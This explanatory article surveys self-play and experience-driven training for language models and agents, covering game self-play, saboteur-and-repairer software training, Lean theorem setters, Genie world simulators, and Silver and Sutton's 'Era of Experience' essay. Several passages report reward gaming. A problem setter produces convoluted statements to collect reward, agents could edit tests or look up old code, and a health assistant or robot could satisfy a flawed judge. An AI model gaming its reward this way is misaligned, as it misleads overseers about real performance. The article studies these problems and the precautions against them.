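*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the opponent and the exact result by having language models play text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The only reward comes at the end of the game, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

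The two sides of a game are often unequal. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first wins more often, so a win by the second player says more about how well it played. The software therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each side of each game, and training uses the difference:

$$A = R - b$$

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing early in training, a failure Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse".

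They also tested whether the opponent has to improve. Training collapsed against a random opponent. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which stayed fixed, the model's win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5%, but its scores on other tests levelled off, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model kept winning about 51% of its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself, and its reasoning scores rose further.

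Self-play training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of maths and general reasoning, none of which involved games. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues think habits of reasoning carried over from the games. GPT-4.1, which they used to label the transcripts, found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of the maths solutions. Calculating expected values, which helps in poker, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions.

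Models that could already reason gained much less. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's chains of thought rose from 60.4% to 61.8%, and an instruction-trained Llama model rose by 2 points. The simplest explanation is that pretrained models mostly learned from the games to reason step by step before answering, which models also learn from other training.

The games also limit how much a model can improve through self-play. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and mathematicians have worked out the best strategy for Kuhn poker. Once a model plays these games well, playing against a copy of itself gets no harder, whereas Go is complex enough that AlphaZero always had room to improve.

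### Breaking software in order to repair it

Software offers harder problems with a checker attached, since tests show whether a program still works. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* by Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), one 32-billion-parameter model from Meta plays both saboteur and repairer on real software projects:

1. **Break.** The model finds out how to run a project's tests, then changes the code so that some of them fail.
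2. **Hide.** It removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, as if the bug had slipped past the developers.
3. **Check.** The software confirms that the original code passes the tests, that the broken code fails them, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
4. **Repair.** The model, in its other role, sees the missing tests as a description of what the code should do, and tries to make them pass.

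If the repairer fixes the bug in a share $s$ of its attempts, the saboteur earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug fixed in one of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.775, and one fixed in seven of eight receives −0.575. The software also turns failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes developers make while trying to fix something else.

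The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a copy trained on the same projects with bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Inventing new bugs throughout training worked better than reusing a stored collection of earlier ones. The reward for choosing the right difficulty made almost no difference, much as in *Absolute Zero*, but the researchers' instructions did matter. When they just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes. It learned more once they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

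The result has been hard to reproduce at small scale. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a different model, starting from only 101 software problems. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1% after two rounds, about as much as scores varied between repeated tests. To see why, they examined 63 bugs that the model had tried to repair four times each. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three, so it could learn nothing from 79% of the bugs.

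Their remedy adds a stronger model as a teacher. When the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student first imitates the teacher's repairs. It then tries again, and GRPO trains it on tasks where it now succeeds some of the time. This raised the score to 31.7%, compared with 29.9% for a simpler way of adding the same teacher. However, much of the guidance now comes from the teacher rather than from the student's own attempts.

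### When the problem setter games its reward

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, a setter wrote a simpler related one, and the solver practised on both.

This worked at first, but after about 4 million attempts, a setter rewarded only for difficulty began to produce long, convoluted statements, most of them alternatives joined by "or". Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The statements were hard enough to earn reward, and the solver could prove some of them, but practising on them didn't help it with the original theorems. Like the agent in the boat race, the setter was earning reward without achieving the intended goal.

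Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the model that scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem. The setter's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With the Guide, the setter's problems stayed close to normal in length and form. The Guide had a modest effect on results. Curves fitted to the two runs level off at 67.1% of theorems solved with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and such estimates can shift by about a point.

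Showing the setter an unsolved theorem mattered more. A setter that invented problems freely improved the solver no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. An untrained setter, like the fixed Gemini model that wrote AlphaProof's variants, helped only until the solver could handle everything it produced.

With the Guide, the small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, but it made 6.3 million attempts, while the large model made about 13,000, four per theorem. Better evidence for self-play is that it proved nearly a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

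### Practising for one problem, or starting from nothing

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to prepare for a single hard programming problem when there is no way to check answers to it. One target problem asks, for each number in a list, for the largest common divisor of any group of $K$ numbers that includes it. The problem setter produces easier related problems, such as finding the largest integer that divides at least $K$ numbers in the list.

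The setter works without a checker by drafting a program first and then writing a problem statement to fit what the program does. Python runs the program to get the answers, so a mistake in the program slightly changes the problem, but the answers are still correct. The solver trains on these problems and then attempts the target.

The share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and no checker for the target. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested only problems that the model could already solve occasionally, and the method failed when the model almost never found the answer. This failure fits Yue and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's rare successes more common.

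In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further than AlphaZero by removing even the rules of a particular game. Two small networks start from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time.

The generator received a reward for programs whose output would push the learner's weights in the direction they had recently been moving. Rewarding it for unpredictable output would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything but contain nothing to learn. Within 512 rounds the generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers, which random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds to find on average.

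The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more compute, which suggests that some of what language models learn from human data is general structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting. The networks had under 25 million parameters, and the researchers used a little natural data to choose the training settings.

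This method can't teach a model facts about the world, such as who won an election or how a particular company's software works, because running programs doesn't reveal them. Wei and colleagues make the same objection to *Absolute Zero*. Someone who spent years alone with a Python interpreter would master Python but still know nothing about what real software projects contain. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules fully define the game. In other domains, a system has to get its information from human data, the world itself, or something that imitates the world.

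### Simulators learned from video

The original Dreamer learned a model of one environment and practised inside it for 15 steps at a time. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in September 2025, applies the same idea to Minecraft. It learns its simulator from recordings of people playing, then improves its policy entirely within that simulator. It was the first agent to collect diamonds without playing the real game during training. Collecting them takes a long chain of steps, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its games.

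Google DeepMind's Genie models are more general. A user types a description, and the model generates a world that the user or an agent can move around in. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3, from August 2025, produces 24 frames a second and takes up to a minute of earlier frames into account. It builds no explicit map, so a tree is still there when the agent turns back only if the network predicts it from earlier frames.

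Genie predicts images, whereas MuZero could ignore any detail that didn't affect the score of the one game it was trained on. A simulator meant for any task has to reproduce every detail, because any of them might matter.

DeepMind has used Genie 3 to test SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses Gemini to interpret the instructions and reason about what to do. It can also practise on tasks that Gemini sets and judges. Genie 3 needs a separate judge because, as The Decoder notes, it responds only to the agent's actions and receives no information about the agent's goal. In a game program's simulator, the rules determine the score as well as the next position.

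The latest version, Genie 4, appeared on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the previous limit. That would be 2,880 frames at 24 frames a second, but it is still short for an agent whose task lasts hours, such as finishing a Pokémon game. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details can drift when a simulation runs longer.

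Genie 4 has also brought learned simulators closer to use in planning at decision time. In an experiment that The Free Press Journal describes, a Gemini model broke a robot's task into steps, and Genie 4 simulated them so that the robot could rehearse before acting. This is the simplest form of MuZero's search, following a single sequence of actions. Rehearsal helps only if the simulator is right about what matters, such as whether a cup slips. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching much further inside a learned model made MuZero agents worse, and a simulator of the whole physical world can be wrong in more ways than a simulator of Pac-Man.

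### The "Era of Experience"

In the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They reasoned that a system trained to imitate people can approach the best of what people have written, but has no way to find out that the experts are wrong. Human grading of its answers doesn't fully solve this, because a grader who judges an idea before anyone tries it will mark down good ideas that look bad, as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37.

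They propose instead an agent that keeps adapting to one long stream of experience for months or years. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* adds that such agents would use world models to predict the consequences of their actions. The rewards would come from measured results, so a health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep rather than from someone's opinion of its advice.

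Silver left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes its goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund, according to *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, writes that it has hired DeepMind veterans and plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game programs. The case for the company so far rests on those methods'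 results in games.

Sutton has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, both self-play on invented problems and practice inside Genie will eventually stop improving agents, which will need to learn while in use.

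One obstacle to learning on the job is **catastrophic forgetting**, in which a network loses old abilities as it trains on new material. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers this "totally curable" with ideas from continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network so that it can go on learning.

### Have language models already entered it?

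The Decoder notes that many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind think language models can still improve a lot. Their best argument is that the ceiling applies only to models trained purely by imitation, and the leading models have not relied on imitation alone since 2024. R1-Zero learned from whether its answers were right, without being shown how to reach them. The models of 2026 began with human text and have since found results that nobody had written down, including the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. GPT-6.2 Astra also worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by playing them.

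Go gives Silver and Sutton's argument limited support. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any professional after further training by self-play. Only the network trained purely to imitate people stopped improving at a low standard of play.

The essay's argument is stronger on what happens after training. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights however long someone uses it, and it remembers earlier work only through notes that its harness puts back into the prompt. *Test-Time Self-Play* changes the weights after deployment, but only to prepare for one problem. An agent that became a better accountant by doing one company's accounts for a year would be new, and it isn't clear that better reasoning or a longer memory file would produce one.

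Both approaches still need a reward, which is hard to specify outside games. Software comes closest to having one, but the bug-repair experiments needed precautions that Go doesn't. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring, in case the agent has edited them, and delete the project's history so that the agent can't look up the old code. They also never ask the model to describe a bug in ordinary language, because no program can reliably judge the quality of such a description. Similarly, in a less controlled setting, a health assistant rewarded for measured sleep could learn to recommend whatever makes the tracker record more sleep.

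Bailey and colleagues suggest how self-play might extend beyond domains where results can be checked. To train a robot, a language model could write the goals, a simulator like Genie could provide the surroundings, and a model that understands images could judge success. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own work imperfectly, so a perfect judge may not be necessary. But a robot trained this way would be rewarded for whatever the judge accepted, such as a cup that looked clean only from the camera's side.
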